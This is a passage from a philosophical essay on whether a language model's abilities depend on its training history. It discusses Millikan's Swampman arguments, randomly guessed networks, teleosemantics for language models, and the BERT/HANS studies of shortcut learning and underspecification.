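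The disagreement about Macaffee would end after one trip through the door, because the history Millikan requires can be very short. She holds that anything you discover you can bring about immediately becomes an ability. For example, a child who has once seen strawberries turn vanilla ice cream pink knows how to make pink ice cream.

### What learning and selection contribute

Suppose somebody learned word processing fifteen years ago on a program that Millikan calls WordPrefab 2.2, and no copy of it survives. They would fail on any computer they are likely to meet. Millikan says they still know how to do word processing, because everyone who does it relies on some program, just as everyone who swims uses some stroke. They have the ability but no opportunity to use it. They would succeed on a computer running WordPrefab 2.2, and that condition is the relevant one, out of all those imaginable,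 because they learned the skill under it.

Millikan concludes that history links an ability to the conditions for exercising it. On her account, a learned ability to do A has two requirements. First, learning must have shaped some mechanism in the person for doing A, and evolution must have selected that mechanism to do that kind of learning. Second, the person must still be disposed to succeed at A under the conditions that accounted for their earlier successes. A brain injury can therefore take away an ability, whatever the person's past. An ability always comes with a disposition, but the ability to swim doesn't correspond to any single disposition, because different swimmers learned under different conditions.

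The account is simpler for innate abilities, where a mechanism has the ability to do what natural selection kept it for doing. Natural selection equipped Millikan to learn to identify things like her husband or a 1969 Plymouth Valiant, though not to identify them without learning. In their review of the book, *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, Papineau and Shea (2002) explain how a learned ability gets its purpose from the mechanism behind it. A person's face-recognition mechanism exists because it helped their ancestors recognise faces. When it learns a new face, the purpose of what it has learned is to recognise that face, even though no ancestor ever saw that face.

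On this account, abilities can therefore cover new cases. Someone who learned to add from a few hundred sums can have the ability to do others. Millikan also treats working something out as a form of learning, so people may know how to make a repair they have never attempted.

Her account also explains "trying" without requiring an intention. To try to do A is to run a mechanism designed to do A until it succeeds or fails. Vetter's cyclist on the wet road is trying to keep her balance because she learned her movements for that purpose. She also counts as trying under Harding and Sharadin's perturbation test, which does not depend on what she learned.

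### The case for requiring history

The best argument for including history in the definition of an ability is that history separates what a system does because of learning or design from what it does by chance. History also provides a standard for success and failure. A list of everything a system is disposed to do doesn't show which of those behaviours are mistakes.

Millikan gives the example of two-year-olds who call lions and tigers "kitty". Some psychologists infer that these children have a different category from adults. She suggests that the children may instead be mistaking lions for very big house cats. If their concept covered whatever they were disposed to call "kitty", they couldn't be wrong. Similarly, a child who keeps falling off a bicycle has partly learned to ride it, rather than fully learned to do something else.

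The same question arises about the model that adds without carrying and answers 115 to 58 + 67. It gets 55% of two-digit sums right, those whose units add up to less than ten. It is also perfect at a different task, adding without carrying. Harding and Sharadin's perturbation test counts its answers as attempts at addition, but equally as attempts at this other task. When Harding and Sharadin look for changes that separate rival explanations, the answer 115 favours the other task. On a historical account, the model's training settles the question. The model is a poor adder if its developers trained it on correct sums and the loss function penalised answers like 115.

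A defender of the behavioural account can reply that testers supply their own standard. Someone testing whether a model can add compares its answers with the true sums, and doesn't need a view about what the model is for. This is a good reply about scoring, but it helps Harding and Sharadin less, because they have to know what the model was attempting before they can calculate a success rate.

Millikan also uses history to decide which circumstances count. In *On Swampkinds* she considers the suggestion that Swampman's thoughts are about whatever he would respond to in suitable surroundings, and asks which surroundings are suitable. She asks whether we may give him glasses if he is short-sighted and, if so, whether we may also give him an electron microscope with a manual. She also asks whether his reactions still count if he is at Disneyland among mechanical rabbits. She sees no principled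 way to answer these questions from his present state. For Davidson, we can look at the conditions under which he acquired his concepts.

Her account also suggests a reason to exclude prompts that give the answer away, because the model did not learn to add with such prompts. Applying this reason requires knowing what the model learned from. Harding and Sharadin's appeal to the best explanation can work without that information when the rival explanations predict different outputs.

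### How Swampman would do tomorrow

Davidson played the piano, so Swampman could play it tomorrow as well as Davidson would have, and could give a concert if someone hired him. The main objection to the historical account is that it implies Swampman can't play the piano, which seems perverse.

Taken strictly, the account even implies that ten years of piano lessons wouldn't give Swampman the ability to play. Macaffee needs only one success to turn his luck into an ability, but he has learning mechanisms that evolution selected, which Swampman lacks. A historical theorist can avoid this implication by following David Papineau, who regards learning as a selection process in its own right. What Swampman learns after leaving the swamp could then have a purpose even though his brain had none at the start.

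Millikan first considers whether the dispute is only about words. William James described campers arguing over whether one of them had gone round a squirrel that kept facing him from the far side of a tree trunk. He had been north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but never behind it. Once the campers separated these two senses of "going round", they had nothing left to argue about. The word "thinking" could be ambiguous in the same way. In ordinary people, evolution, learning, the wiring of the brain and behaviour all go together, but the imaginary Swampman has the wiring and behaviour without the history of evolution and learning.

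She answers that the distinction matters to science. She calls a group a real kind if what we learn about some members carries over to others for a good reason. Human beings are a real kind, because they get their genes by copying from a common pool and selection keeps removing harmful variants. Davidson and Swampman belong to another real kind, because they have the same inner constitution. We could learn that Davidson speaks French with an accent by examining Swampman, but never by studying human beings in general. Swampman does not belong to the human kind, so psychologists' findings about people apply to him only because they apply to Davidson, whom he resembles.

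In this reply, Millikan concedes that their shared constitution is a very good reason to expect the same of Davidson and Swampman, so anyone who wants to predict Swampman's playing can ignore his past. But in her view he lacks a standard of proper working, and his organs function well or badly only relative to somebody's interests. She writes that if his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, that is as much its function as thinking. A concert audience has interests, though, and these are enough for it to tell a good performance from a bad one.

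Karen Neander's reply, as Millikan reports it, is that biologists define a species by descent, which excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*, and that philosophers have no business changing the definition. Millikan agrees about the biology, but she thinks that anyone who appeals to it still has to show that the question is about more than how we use a word.

Both also point out how unlikely Swampman is. Millikan adds, as comic relief, that biologists have told her that large molecules such as haemoglobin do not form when their parts are thrown together. Physics might allow the decay of Davidson's body to run in reverse, but the resulting Swampman would also work in reverse, with energy streaming out of his eyes.

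Papineau replies that the connection between thought and biological purpose is a discovery about how thought works in the actual world, like the discovery that water is H₂O. An imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water doesn't refute the chemistry, and he thinks an imaginary duplicate doesn't refute the theory of thought either. This is a good defence of an explanation of how people and animals came to think, but it is less convincing for a definition of ability in artificial networks, because people can actually build networks with unusual histories.

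### Two files with identical weights

Suppose a developer trains a language model that can add and saves its weights in a file. A device elsewhere fills a second file with random bits, and by chance the two files are identical. For a model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is about one in ten to the power of 4.8 billion. If the same software runs both files, they produce identical next-token probabilities for any given prompt, through the same internal steps.

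Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so for them the two files contain the same model, with one set of abilities. On a strict historical account, the first file contains a model that can add, and the second contains something that merely outputs sums. This account can still say that an ordinary copy of the trained file can add, because the copy's weights, unlike the random file's, derive from training by copying, much as an animal's genes derive from its ancestors'.

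The historical theorist has to accept that neither testing the two files nor examining their weights could show which one contains the ability. If someone lost the labels, only a record of each file's history could settle it. The account is also a poor guide to risk. If the model could explain how to make a nerve agent, a regulator would have to restrict both files, because anyone who asked either of them would get the same instructions. A historical theorist can say that the random file has a dangerous disposition rather than a dangerous ability, but safety tests are meant to detect dispositions, so whether the model also has the ability makes no practical difference.

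A defender of the behavioural account has to accept that the random file can add even though nothing made that likely, and that its errors count as errors only relative to a task somebody has in mind. The defender also can't count learning as part of what makes a success genuine, and has to distinguish ability from luck by what the model would do on other questions or by how it works inside. These consequences seem easy to accept in the case of the two files. The random file arose by luck, but its answers are no longer lucky in the sense that matters to a user, because the same weights will keep producing them.

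The random file gains a selection history if a developer tries it, finds that it adds and keeps it for that reason. Millikan says that an ability is what a system was "maintained or selected for doing", which seems to fit a file kept for adding. But the file doesn't fit her account of learned abilities, which requires a learning mechanism with a purpose of its own.

Ordinary training does not fit that account easily either, because engineers, rather than evolution, designed the procedures that adjust a model's weights. A historical theorist could trace the purpose of those procedures to the engineers. Alternatively, the theorist could agree with Papineau that learning is itself a selection process, but would then face the difficult question of what training on text selects for.

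### Networks found by guessing

Nobody will ever draw a large trained model's exact weights at random. But many different settings of the weights can perform the same task, and a random search needs to find only one. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried such a search on small classification tasks in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*.

Modern networks have so many weights that they can fit the training data in many ways, including ways that fail on new data. Many researchers thought that gradient descent, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights during training, was needed to steer a network towards the settings that work on new data. Chiang and colleagues tested this belief by comparing gradient descent with methods that don't compute gradients. The simplest, guess-and-check, draws all the weights uniformly at random and tests the network on the training examples. If the network gets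 any of them wrong, the program discards it and draws all the weights again. With very few training examples, the networks that passed were about as accurate on test data as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the version that uses a sample of the data at each step.

The restriction to few examples is severe. If a random network had an even chance of getting each two-way choice right, about one in 1,024 would fit ten examples, but only about one in a trillion would fit forty. For some larger image tests, with five examples of each class, Chiang and colleagues used Pattern Search, which also avoids gradients but does not start afresh with every guess. In slides for a conference talk, they acknowledge that Pattern Search may behave somewhat like gradient descent, so guess-and-check is the cleaner comparison. They also limit their conclusions to small tasks and to networks with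 far more weights than the data require.

The slides report that guess-and-check did better on test data with wider networks (those with more units in each layer). But Peleg and Hein later compared random and gradient-trained networks that fit the training data perfectly, and concluded that the benefit of extra width came from gradient descent, not the architecture.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, offer a mathematical explanation of why guessing can work. They imagine a learner that picks at random among all the settings of a large network that fit the training data. The network has width $W$ and depth $D$ (its number of layers), and a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could explain the data. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that with high probability the learner's error rate on new data is at most about

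$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. An error here is a prediction that misses the true value by more than a fixed tolerance.

The bound depends on the size of the small network as well as the large one. The large network has roughly $W^2D$ weights, and if $W$ is 1,000, $w$ is 10 and $d$ is 3, the product $wdWD$ is about 33 times smaller than that. It is smaller because the small network can be built into the large one in an enormous number of ways. With enough training data, settings that do the small network's job far outnumber those that fit the examples and then fail elsewhere. Madhow and Wang prove a similar, weaker bound for data with some wrong labels. The learner must reproduce those labels, but it can still be right about most new cases. They note that nobody could feasibly build such a learner for networks of realistic size, so the theorem explains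 a tendency but is not a practical training method.

Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) left a network's weights at their random starting values and searched for a subset of the connections that would classify images with the rest switched off. They found subnetworks that did this accurately.

None of these networks is a true Swampman, because each went through selection. Guess-and-check discards every network that fails on the training examples, and Ramanujan and colleagues' method selects among connections. The guessed networks have a history of selection but not of learning, since no guess builds on an earlier one. If a historical account requires learning, these networks can't classify anything, however well they do on new data. If it also allows selection, they can have the ability, provided that selecting a network for getting ten images right counts as selecting it for recognising images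 of that kind.

That proviso is hard to justify from history alone. Suppose that guess-and-check finds two networks that each label the same ten training images correctly. The first labels 90% of new images correctly and the second 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Only the first can tell the images apart, but their selection histories don't differ, because the same program drew both networks and kept them for the same reason. Millikan can deny that the second network has the ability, because it is not disposed to succeed on further images like the ones it labelled correctly, but she is then relying on her requirement about present dispositions, not on the one about the past.

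The selection history is still useful as evidence. Fitting a thousand examples is a much harder test than fitting ten, and all else being equal, Madhow and Wang's bound on the network's likely error is a hundred times lower. But the bound describes what usually happens when a learner picks at random from the networks that fit. Finding out whether a particular network is an exception requires testing it on new data.

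## Language models: what training on text selects for

Guess-and-check keeps or discards whole networks, whereas developers of language models mostly adjust a single network a little at a time over many examples. A historical account applies to such a model only if the model's parts have selected functions, which are the effects for which evolution, learning or training kept them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is a selected function because only pumping helped our ancestors survive. Applying the account to a language model therefore requires identifying which of its internal states training kept or strengthened, and because of what effect.

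### What each stage of training rewards

Consider how a model learns to complete "The capital of Australia is". In pre-training, the loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. Suppose the sentence appears ten times in the training data, seven times with "Canberra" and three times, by mistake, with "Sydney". The total loss is

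$$-7\log p_C - 3\log p_S$$

which is lowest when $p_C$, the probability of "Canberra", is 0.7 and $p_S$, the probability of "Sydney", is 0.3. Pre-training strengthens whatever brings the model's probabilities closer to these frequencies, even though three of the ten sentences are false. Still, a state that carries information about the facts can help with prediction. If careful writers say "Canberra" and careless ones say "Sydney", the model can lower its loss further by picking up signs of a careful writer.

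In fine-tuning on human judgements, a second network that has learned to predict how people would rank responses provides the grades. Raters who know Australia's capital prefer "Canberra", so the updates strengthen states that lead to that answer. If most raters thought the capital was Sydney, the same procedure would strengthen states that lead to "Sydney".

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the rater with a program, which compares the model's final answer with a key or runs the model's code on test cases. An attempt at 58 + 67 is rewarded if it ends in 125 but not if it ends in 115. If the program checks only the final answer, faulty working that happens to reach 125 gets the same reward as sound working. If the sums are varied enough, faulty working seldom reaches the right answer across many of them, so sound working should get more reward in the long run.

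### Adjusting one network

Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, with some leaving more descendants than others. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single model rather than a population, so it might seem that it doesn't involve selection.

However, a selected function requires only that something persists or grows because of its effects, and gradient descent meets that requirement. Take a network with a single weight $w$, which multiplies a signal $s$ to give the output $ws$. If the desired output is $y$ and the loss is $(ws - y)^2$, one step of gradient descent replaces $w$ with

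$$w - 2\eta s(ws - y)$$

where $\eta$ is a small number called the learning rate. With $w = 0.2$, $s = 1$, $y = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the weight rises to 0.36. It rises because a larger contribution from the signal brings the output closer to the target. When the signal is absent ($s = 0$), it contributes nothing and the weight stays the same.

Philosophers on both sides of the debate about language models accept that training is selection in a broad sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, count learning as a source of functions alongside evolution. Their critic Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the selection is genuine, since gradient descent retains some internal configurations and not others. The difference from natural selection still matters, because natural selection compares variants that exist, while gradient descent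 only computes which small change to the present network would help. It never tests a different circuit that might have done equally well.

### The case that a model's states can be about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière look at functions to find out whether a model's internal states can be about dogs or uranium, however readers interpret its output. They draw on teleosemantics, a family of theories, including Millikan's, on which a state's function helps determine what it is about. They set two conditions for a state to be about something. The information condition requires the state to carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain. The selection condition requires evolution, learning or training to have kept the state because it carries that information.

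In the standard example, a state in a frog's visual system becomes active when a fly passes, and the frog's ancestors ate because the same kind of state did so in them. If the state becomes active when a pellet passes, it misrepresents the pellet, because its function is to detect flies. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but, as Cojocariu remarks, nobody thinks they have content.

Language models plausibly meet the information condition because people who live in the world wrote their training text. This causal link to the world is indirect, but so are many human ones. Few people have been near enriched uranium, but many others can think and talk about it because they have read or heard about it. Researchers look for information about the world in a model by using probes, which are small programs trained to detect some property from a network's internal activity. *Does ChatGPT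 Have a Mind?* (2024) presents probing results as compelling evidence that this activity carries such information.

Some researchers rely instead on similarities of structure, such as a model having similar internal states for similar colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this is not enough, because it is too easy to find some mapping between two sets of things. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes a middle position, that such a correspondence can make an internal state represent the world if the model uses the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task.

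The selection condition is harder to meet. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts that indirect causal links are not unusual, but points out that a teleosemantic theorist must also find functions directed at particular things in the world. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, which concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this its proximate function and distinguish it from ultimate functions, which the model fulfils by predicting tokens. Their main argument is that fine-tuning for factual accuracy creates an ultimate function. An answer's accuracy depends on how the world is, so states survive this training partly because they carry information about it.

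Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers could read off from its internal activity which squares held the current player's pieces and which held the opponent's. When they edited the activity to change a piece from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Because the legal moves in Othello depend on the position, tracking the position is an efficient way to predict the next move. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think that the states that track the position acquired the function of doing so. They don't assume that this carries over to most text, which follows few rules as strict as Othello's.

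Examples in a prompt might also create temporary functions, even though the model's weights stay fixed. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because any such function disappears when the model has finished with the prompt.

### Statistics, beliefs and borrowed standards

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that models have trouble meeting the selection condition. According to the paper, the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of outputs. The example of Australia's capital shows why this is plausible. Pre-training rewards a 70/30 split between "Canberra" and "Sydney", and fine-tuning rewards whichever city the raters believe is the capital, so neither stage checks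 the answer against the world itself.

Othello-GPT is some evidence against the claim about pre-training, because researchers found a representation of the board inside it and could change its predictions by editing that representation. A defender of the objection can answer that training kept the representation only because it helps predict which moves follow which. The claim about beliefs is more convincing when the reward comes from raters than when answers can be checked. When a program runs a model's code on test cases, the reward depends on what the code does, and nobody needs to believe anything about the code. But people write the tests, and training rewards code that fits any mistakes in them.

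Cojocariu asks what standard the states have to meet to survive training. For a frog, what happens in the world sets the standard, because the same animal that has the state goes hungry if it misses flies. A language model's states only have to produce acceptable text. A rater who marks an answer as factual compares it with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world is derived from the rater's.

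He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, so it stops firing when the fly goes away. Real fires are among the remote causes of a model's weights, because people who had seen fires wrote about them, but the weights don't respond to any fire now. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon comes to mean a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

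Coelho Mollo and Millière's uranium example partly answers this. Somebody who has only read about uranium isn't coupled to any, yet their thoughts are about it. In a 2026 summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a text-trained model depends on such indirect links for everything, and that this makes it substantially different from people and animals. The Mars example seems to show that the model is wrong about Mars, not that its states are about nothing. A settler who had never heard of the vacuum would make the same mistake, and a user could correct the model by describing the conditions in the prompt. The example is a useful reminder that a model's abilities may depend on the conditions it learned under, much as the ability of Millikan's typist depended on WordPrefab 2.2.

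Newer systems also weaken the objection. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot-control models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that developers train on images, bodily states and sequences of actions. Training keeps some of the models' states because those states help the robot bring about a physical result, which is closer to the frog's situation. Cojocariu would still object that processing huge batches of recorded data differs from a series of encounters with the world, but that objection is about how the system learns, not about learning from text.

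### Functions given by designers and users

The dispute so far assumes that functions come from history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, rejects this assumption. ("Etiological" means based on how something came about, and metasemantics is the study of what gives a state its content.) AI systems are artefacts, and the abstract argues that their functions come partly from people's intentions. A system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

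Engineers don't design a network's internal parts and often don't know what they do, but a part still has a deployment function if it contributes to the system's intended use. The abstract's example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted the concrete to last in the sea, and the minerals contribute to that by forming the structures.

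Like selected functions, deployment functions provide a standard for error, since a component that fails to make its contribution is malfunctioning. According to the abstract, deployment functions also fit better with the work of researchers who study the insides of models. Those researchers usually want to know how a component contributes to a present task, or why it might fail at one, and what training once rewarded may not matter for either question.

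This proposal avoids the awkward conclusion about the file of random bits, because the file's adding circuit has the function of adding as soon as somebody uses the file to do sums. The drawback is that a function can change without any change in the model, if the model's owner decides to use it for something else. An ability does not change in this way. A chatbot can still translate after a company stops using it for translation.

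### From a selected function to an ability

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw a conclusion about what language models' internal states represent. They do not claim that the models understand anything or have cognitive capacities, and inferring what a model can do from what its internal states represent takes further steps.

If Othello-GPT has a state whose selected function is to track the board, that state can be wrong, for example by representing an opponent's piece as the current player's. It also follows that tracking the board helped reduce the loss at some point in training, so the model made some use of the information. This bears on the historical half of Millikan's account of learned abilities, but not on her requirement that the model still be disposed to succeed.

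It doesn't follow that the model reliably predicts legal moves. The state may have helped only a little, or later training may have stopped it from affecting the output. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a state can have a function and often be inaccurate. Prey animals, for example, often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them little harm compared with missing a predator. It also doesn't follow that the model can win at Othello or describe the position in English, since either would require using the information in ways that may never have helped it predict legal moves.

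The function of an internal state may imply little about what a system can do. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also tune to guide successful behaviour. If a controller keeps an oven at 200 degrees, its temperature signal plausibly has the function of carrying information about the oven, but that function gives the controller no ability beyond keeping the oven at that temperature.

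A model may also be able to do something without its states having the matching function. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that has only been pre-trained but, by coincidence, has exactly the same weights as a model that was also fine-tuned. In their view, the first model's states represent at most what pre-training gave them the function of representing. Yet the two models, like the two identical files, would behave the same way. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly argues, on different grounds, that competence in worldly matters does not require states directed at the world, at least in the case of understanding. Someone who accepts the paper's objection could therefore still hold that a model can answer questions about geography.

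A historical account of abilities does not depend on resolving the dispute about representation. Its central claim about addition would be that training strengthened some mechanism because that mechanism produced correct sums, which could be true even if nothing in the mechanism represents numbers. But the account does require identifying which of the mechanism's effects led training to strengthen it.

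### Selection of and selection for

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober describes a toy that sorts balls. It is a closed cylinder divided into levels, each with smaller holes than the one above. When a child shakes it, the smallest balls, which are the only green ones, fall to the bottom. There is selection of green balls, but no selection for being green. The selection is for being small, because size determines which balls fit through the holes. This cannot be learned from a list of the balls that reached the bottom, since they are all both small and green. It can be learned by looking at the holes or by trying a large green ball, which would stay at the top.

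Sober's distinction helps with the dispute about human raters. Most answers that raters believe are also true, so fine-tuning selects true answers along with believed ones. When raters believe a false answer or disbelieve a true one, fine-tuning rewards the answer they believe, which supports the argument of the ICML paper. But truth affects what raters believe, whereas a ball's colour in the toy doesn't affect its size. For example, raters believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia largely because it is. Coelho Mollo and Millière can therefore say that fine-tuning selects for truth by way of belief, though only on topics where raters' beliefs depend on the facts.

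A harder case arises when two features of the training examples always occur together and the network can use either. Suppose a developer trains a tiny network to recognise favourable product reviews. In the training set, every favourable review contains both the word "excellent" and an exclamation mark, and no unfavourable review contains either. The network has one detector for the word and one for the mark. Each gives a signal of 1 when it finds its target and 0 otherwise. The output is

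$$w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the signals and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their weights. The desired output is 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one, and anything above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "favourable". The loss is the squared error, as before. Because the two signals are equal in every training review, gradient descent always changes the two weights by the same amount. It raises them until they add up to 1, but it never changes the difference between them. The table compares two networks that differ only in their starting weights.

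| | Weight on "excellent" | Weight on "!" | Output for "excellent" without "!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.2 at the start, 0.6 at the end | 0 at the start, 0.4 at the end | 0.6 (favourable) |
| Network B | 0 at the start, 0.4 at the end | 0.2 at the start, 0.6 at the end | 0.4 (unfavourable) |

Both networks have a loss of 0.64 on their first favourable review, and their losses remain equal at every later step. Training adds 0.4 to each weight in both networks. Yet the networks give different outputs for a review that says "excellent" and ends in a full stop. The record of rewards is the same for both networks, so it can't show which feature either one relies on.

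Looking at how the developer labelled the reviews, as one looks at the holes in Sober's toy, gives a standard for errors but doesn't show that either network meets it. If the labels came from readers' judgements of whether the reviewer liked the product, then the network's task was to recognise approval, and the exclamation mark was only a clue. But both detectors grew stronger because they helped to reproduce the labels, and no review in the training set would have penalised relying too heavily on one of them.

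Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided once theories of representation are treated as scientific explanations. A scientist can often choose the description that best explains a system's successes. In this case, though, both descriptions explain every success in training, and the choice between them matters only for new reviews. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest in their 2026 summary that a model's states may track features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match any human concept, so the best description may be an unfamiliar one.

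A full training history includes the starting weights as well as the rewards, and an investigator could use them to calculate that Network A will rely on the word and Network B on the mark. But that calculation only works out the final weights, which the investigator could read directly from the finished networks. Millikan's requirement about present dispositions doesn't distinguish the networks either, if it covers only the conditions behind their earlier successes. Both networks still answer correctly whenever the word and the mark occur together or are both absent, so telling them apart requires a review that contains only one of the two.

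## One hundred fine-tuned BERT models: same training, different abilities

Real language models can differ in the same way as Networks A and B. The best-known example involves the early language model BERT and natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (the hypothesis must be true if the premise is), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, has 392,702 labelled pairs for training and further pairs from the same source for testing. BERT gets about 84% of the test pairs right.

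### Three shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that some of this success came from shortcuts. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Changing the premise to "The actor was paid by the judge" keeps the word overlap but removes the entailment.

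The researchers tested three shortcuts. A model using the lexical overlap shortcut assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. The subsequence shortcut applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. The constituent shortcut also requires that run to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

McCoy and colleagues then built a test called HANS, making 30,000 pairs by filling templates with different nouns and verbs. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. A model that always followed the shortcuts would score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, while random guessing would score about 50% on both. The table shows how BERT scored after training on MNLI.

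| Shortcut | Example of a pair it gets wrong | BERT's score when the shortcut is right | BERT's score when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

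These scores are close to what the shortcuts alone would produce. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", BERT scored 0%. People did much better, with three linguists averaging 97% and online workers averaging 76%. The workers did about as well when the shortcut was wrong (77%) as when it was right (75%), so the shortcuts don't explain their mistakes.

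BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. An earlier study found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute the failure largely to the training data, which did little to show how that information bears on inference. In MNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation but the hypothesis does not, so a model could learn to treat them as a special case and keep the shortcut for everything else.

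The 261 pairs make up less than 0.07% of the training set. If such pairs are equally rare in the ordinary test, two otherwise identical models will differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point when one gets all of these pairs right and the other gets them all wrong. The training loss and the ordinary test score can therefore do little to distinguish the two models.

### Training BERT a hundred times

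If the training data barely determine whether a model learns grammar or shortcuts, something else must. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) investigated this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI a hundred times. Every run started from the same pre-trained BERT and used the same examples and settings. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels.

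| Test | Lowest of the 100 models | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test (MNLI) | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| Swapped subject and object: "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase: "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive: "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

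The models' scores on the ordinary test were all within 1.2 percentage points of each other, and any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of its pairs on average. But on sentences with the subject and object swapped, one model was always wrong and another was right about two times in three. This swap is a relevant change as the perturbation test defines it, so a model that answers "entailment" regardless of the order of the nouns fails that test.

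The best models were probably making some use of word order. The best score, 66%, is not much better than chance, but random guessing would also get half of the other HANS pairs wrong, and all hundred models got at least 93% of the lexical overlap pairs right when the shortcut gave the right answer. Harding and Sharadin's account requires reliable success, so it implies that none of the hundred could handle swapped sentences, though some came much closer than others.

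McCoy and colleagues suggest that the models differ because many settings of the weights give an equally low loss, and the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one a run reaches. They contrast the models with children, who hear very different sentences but tend to arrive at the same grammar.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that this happens throughout machine learning. A pipeline is everything that produces a model, including the data, architecture and training procedure. Let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the set of models that a pipeline could return whose expected error on data from the training source is about the same and nearly minimal. The pipeline is underspecified if $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains many different models. Which of them it returns is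 arbitrary, because models are selected only by their error on that kind of data.

The ordinary test can't detect the problem, because every model in $\mathcal{F}^*$ passes it. As Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a good score on a held-out test guarantees nothing about performance on data from a different distribution, such as HANS.

A model may also learn a shortcut for the simpler reason that it improves predictions on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so they helped to predict the diagnosis, and any network that made the best use of the data would have relied on them. Anyone who knows about the ink can predict this fault from the training data, and retraining the network with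 another seed won't remove it. When a pipeline is underspecified, by contrast, training may be able to produce a good model, but whether it does can depend on the seed.

To tell the two situations apart, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, and gave them stress tests, which are designed to reveal what a model relies on. They found underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. For natural language inference, they took five copies of a larger BERT, each pre-trained with a different seed, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. All hundred models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test. Their HANS scores varied widely, and a model's rank on the ordinary test barely predicted its rank on HANS (a correlation of 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27). The ordinary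 test better predicted performance on misspelled sentences, with correlations of about 0.4.

Models from different pre-training runs also differed systematically, so the pre-training seed matters too. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that researchers should read stress-test results as "statements about individual model checkpoints", not about an architecture or a training method.

### Coarse and complete histories

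These experiments make it hard to use training history to decide which models have an ability. A coarse history lists a model's data, objective and architecture. The hundred models that McCoy and colleagues trained share all of these and even started from the same pre-trained weights, so we can't tell from a coarse history which of them handle swapped sentences best. Asking what training selected for doesn't help either, just as it didn't with Networks A and B.

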